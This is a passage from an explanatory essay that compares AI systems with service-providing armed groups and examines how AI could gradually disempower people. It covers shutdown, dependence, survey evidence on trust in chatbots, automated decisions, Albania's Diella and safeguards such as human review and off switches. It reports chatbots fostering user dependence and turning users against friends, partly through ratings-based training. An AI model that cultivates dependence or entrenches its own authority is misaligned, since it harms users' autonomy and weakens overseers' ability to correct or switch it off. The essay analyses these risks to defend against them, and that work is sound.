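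An AI may have other biases, however, and its mistakes would spread further than those of a bad judge, who harms one district. A faulty program can make the same mistake across a whole country on the same day.

The records an AI keeps may entrench it more than anything else. A system that holds a family's medical history, debts and past disputes can serve that family better than a new provider, so leaving gets harder each year. The Houthis fought harder over lists of aid recipients than over a levy on aid. An AI that handled benefits, health care and payments would have much more detailed records than those lists.

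### What an AI lacks

Armed groups have fighters and often hold territory, and many of their members have relatives among the people they rule. An AI has none of these advantages, and it runs in buildings that the police can enter, on electricity that somebody else supplies. A government can therefore shut down an AI more easily than a gang. In spring 2023, OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority.

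Italy could cut off ChatGPT with little disruption because few people relied on it for anything vital at the time. A government could just as easily cut the power to a system that ran its hospitals and pensions, but it would then need another way to run them. An AI can also rely on other people's force. If the law makes a program's eviction rulings final, bailiffs will enforce them.

An AI that tried to rule would also face powerful rivals, because its owners want to control their product, governments want to control the owners, and competing firms want the customers. This rivalry protects people from any single provider, but gradual disempowerment does not require a dominant one. People could become unable to manage without AI even if each of a dozen competing systems were easy to replace.

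In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out conflict. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and every feedback loop makes matters worse. He argues that real people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and sometimes reverse a trend. Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice the danger and act together to stop it. They answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that AI surveillance could help governments stop unrest before it had any effect.

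The history of armed rule partly supports Jedlička. Clans in central Somalia took up arms against al-Shabaab when its demands became too heavy, and indigenous communities in Guerrero kept cartels out for years. But repeated protests in Idlib did not end HTS's rule. People would probably resist an overbearing AI provider too, but they might not succeed.

People can also use a service without obeying its provider, as Telesom's customers do. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that this can change over time, because a system that can only talk gains power to act as its user stops questioning its advice, and the advice itself affects how quickly this happens. A safety check before launch might find that no single answer could do much harm and still miss the effect of years of use.

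Suppose a benefits officer receives 100 recommendations a week from an AI. At first she checks them all and changes five. A year later she is busier and trusts the system, so she checks only ten. The law still names her as the decision-maker, but the AI now decides the other 90 cases.

### Reputation

Well-run clinics made some voters think that Hamas could govern, and a helpful chatbot might improve people's opinion of AI in a similar way. A widely quoted figure suggests this has already happened. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The project consulted more than 6,000 people across 70 countries over seven rounds.

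A newsletter from Project Liberty (2025) reports that 58% of respondents trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trusted elected officials to do so. These were separate questions, so the results do not show that 58% would choose a chatbot over an elected official. The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed about 1,058 people with a question closer to that choice, and 38% trusted AI to make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives would.

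That is still a large minority. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, only family doctors and public research institutions were more trusted than chatbots. The project surveys people through an AI-based interface, which may deter those who dislike AI from taking part.

Trust in chatbots does not seem to carry over to the companies that own them. In the 2025 index, about 55% trusted chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies. In Brooke's experiment in Egypt, by contrast, hearing about the Brotherhood's medical work improved people's opinion of its politicians. An AI company would find it harder than the Brotherhood to turn a good service into political support.

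American evidence also suggests that people can use AI more without trusting it more. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. About 72% had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024, but the share confident that AI would act in the public interest had barely changed, at 46%. Confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, a reversal that probably reflects politics more than experience with AI. The researchers used an online panel rather than a random sample, though they weighted it to resemble the population.

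### Dependence

A few people rely heavily on a chatbot for personal decisions, though most users are not dependent on one. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, looking for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgments or lead them to act against their own values. Two of the paper's four authors gave Anthropic as their affiliation.

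Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But some users asked the chatbot's permission for everyday decisions and told it things like "you know better than me". Others sent romantic messages exactly as the chatbot had written them, and some later regretted it. The researchers could usually see only the conversation, so they mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm.

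Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others. Companies partly use such ratings to train their models, so they could encourage dependence without intending to. In some conversations, Claude also told users that a person in their life was "toxic" or "narcissistic". Gambetta's camorrista had more business when buyers and sellers distrusted each other, and a chatbot that turns users against their friends could likewise make those users rely on it more.

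Potentially disempowering conversations became more common in user-submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the kinds of people who send feedback may have changed. They also caution against treating every lost skill as a loss of power. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still go where she likes as long as satellite navigation works.

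Some users object strongly when a company changes a system they rely on. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users had become attached to the old model, and after an outcry OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. But OpenAI still had the final decision, and it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026 despite more protests.

### Deciding cases

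Taliban courts gained authority because people brought them disputes and then accepted the rulings. An AI that only gives advice does not make such rulings, and most people do not want it to. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier operation. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, wanted AI kept out altogether. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the report, distinguished using a tool from trusting it fully.

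Opinion on government is similar. In a Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans opposed giving AI a role in decisions about how to govern the country, but 70% wanted its help in detecting financial crime, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025). *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment in Germany in which people consistently saw fully autonomous AI decisions in public administration as illegitimate. They were more accepting when AI supported a human official.

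These attitudes could change if AI decisions proved quicker and fairer than those of officials. People might turn to an AI court to escape bribery, as many Afghans turned to Taliban courts. But to accept losing a case there, they would need to respect the law and believe the court had applied it correctly.

Albania has gone furthest in presenting AI as an honest alternative to officials. Its government launched Diella as a chatbot in January 2025. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama named it minister for public procurement and promised tenders "100% free of corruption", according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025).

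More than a year later, Diella had little visible power despite its impressive title. In a speech available by November 2026, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new procurement system. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, which carries the speech, says technology will support every step but humans will still make the decisions. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, hoped to bring AI into procurement by autumn the following year, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

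IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and nobody had been indicted by August 2026. Even so, software cannot prevent tender-rigging if corrupt officials can choose what information it receives or ignore its findings.

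Rama also said that Diella would draw on more than 40 public registers to keep a virtual file on every business, so that firms would no longer have to collect documents before bidding. This could save them a lot of time. But a firm with an error in its file might be shut out of every public tender until someone corrected it. Whoever controlled the files would therefore have real power, even if a human signed each contract.

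### Taxes and force

Al-Shabaab needs checkpoints, receipts and auditors to collect its taxes. A system that handled all of a country's payments would already have records of what people earned and could deduct a share automatically. But the money would go to whoever controlled the accounts, so automatic collection would mainly strengthen governments and the system's owners. An AI could tax people for its own purposes only if it could hold and spend money. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limiting AI ownership of assets as one safeguard.

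An AI provider could also punish people without using soldiers, by withholding what they need. Telesom can already freeze an account, and a system that controlled benefits, medicine and travel permits could do much more damage. But it could not remove a family from disputed land or stop gunmen from entering a data centre without police, soldiers or armed machines that followed its instructions.

Human rulers already have police and soldiers, so AI could add more to their power than it could gain for itself. A ruler with good automated surveillance would need fewer of the informers that the armed groups Kalyvas describes depend on. If autonomous weapons replaced soldiers, there would also be fewer people who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments could then ignore protests that would once have threatened them.

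### Bargaining

The peasants of Zama kept control of their own disputes because they had respected leaders and the FARC had reason to avoid a fight with them. Somali lorry drivers could take another road. In both cases, the armed group would have lost something if people had refused to go along with it.

A strike or a tax boycott would not hurt an AI that needed neither workers nor taxes. People would have to pressure the humans around it by cancelling subscriptions, suing its owners or voting out the government that used it. These methods can work well while the owners need customers and ministers need votes. They would be much weaker in a dictatorship, or if the owners earned most of their money from other machines.

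Zama's peasants could also fall back on their own experience of judging disputes. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns that delegating decisions to AI could destroy this kind of ability. Institutions come to see human judgment as slow and expensive, so they hand more decisions to AI. People then get less practice and become less able to contest the results, although they keep their votes and formal powers. The paper predicts that the loss eventually becomes irreversible. This may be too pessimistic, because people can relearn a skill if they have time and teachers, but a country whose benefits system suddenly failed would have neither.

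### Safeguards

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. Such limits could still make an AI's authority much harder to entrench.

One safeguard is to keep alternatives running. A second AI provider helps if the first fails or raises its prices, unless both run on the same underlying model or in the same data centre. For the most vital services, some human staff need to keep doing the work regularly so that they remember how to carry out the emergency plan.

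People also need to be able to switch providers without losing their records. If a patient can take her records to another clinic in a format the new clinic can read, her old clinic has to serve her well to keep her. The right to switch means little if every employer and government office requires the same system.

Anyone who loses money, housing or liberty because of an automated decision needs a human who can change it. That reviewer must have the facts and enough time to consider them, unlike the benefits officer who could check only ten cases in 100. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which used crude arithmetic rather than AI, shows what can happen without such a reviewer. It demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients based on automated calculations that spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. This made people with irregular work look as if they had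 hidden earnings, and they had to prove that they owed nothing. In 2019 the government conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful, and it later repaid hundreds of millions of dollars. Independent courts made the repayments possible, but only after the scheme had run for years.

Officials need both a way to shut an AI down and practice in doing without it. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 benefit claims a day and the remaining staff can decide 50. If the AI stopped, the backlog would grow by 950 claims a day, and ministers would soon want to turn it back on, whatever was wrong with it. With enough staff to decide the 200 most urgent claims each day, the agency might be able to leave it off for weeks. Officials could test whether they had enough staff by switching the AI off in one region for a day, and repeat the test to see whether dependence was growing.

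These safeguards cost money, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value a safeguard sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to bypass it. A minister looking for savings may want to cut staff who spend most of the year preparing for a failure that has not happened. Countries that pay for such precautions may worry about falling behind those that do not, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think international coordination is necessary.

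None of these safeguards will restrain a government that rules through an AI if that government also runs the alternative services, hears the appeals and controls the off switch. Courts, legislatures and local authorities would need their own powers over the system, including the power to inspect its records and suspend its decisions.
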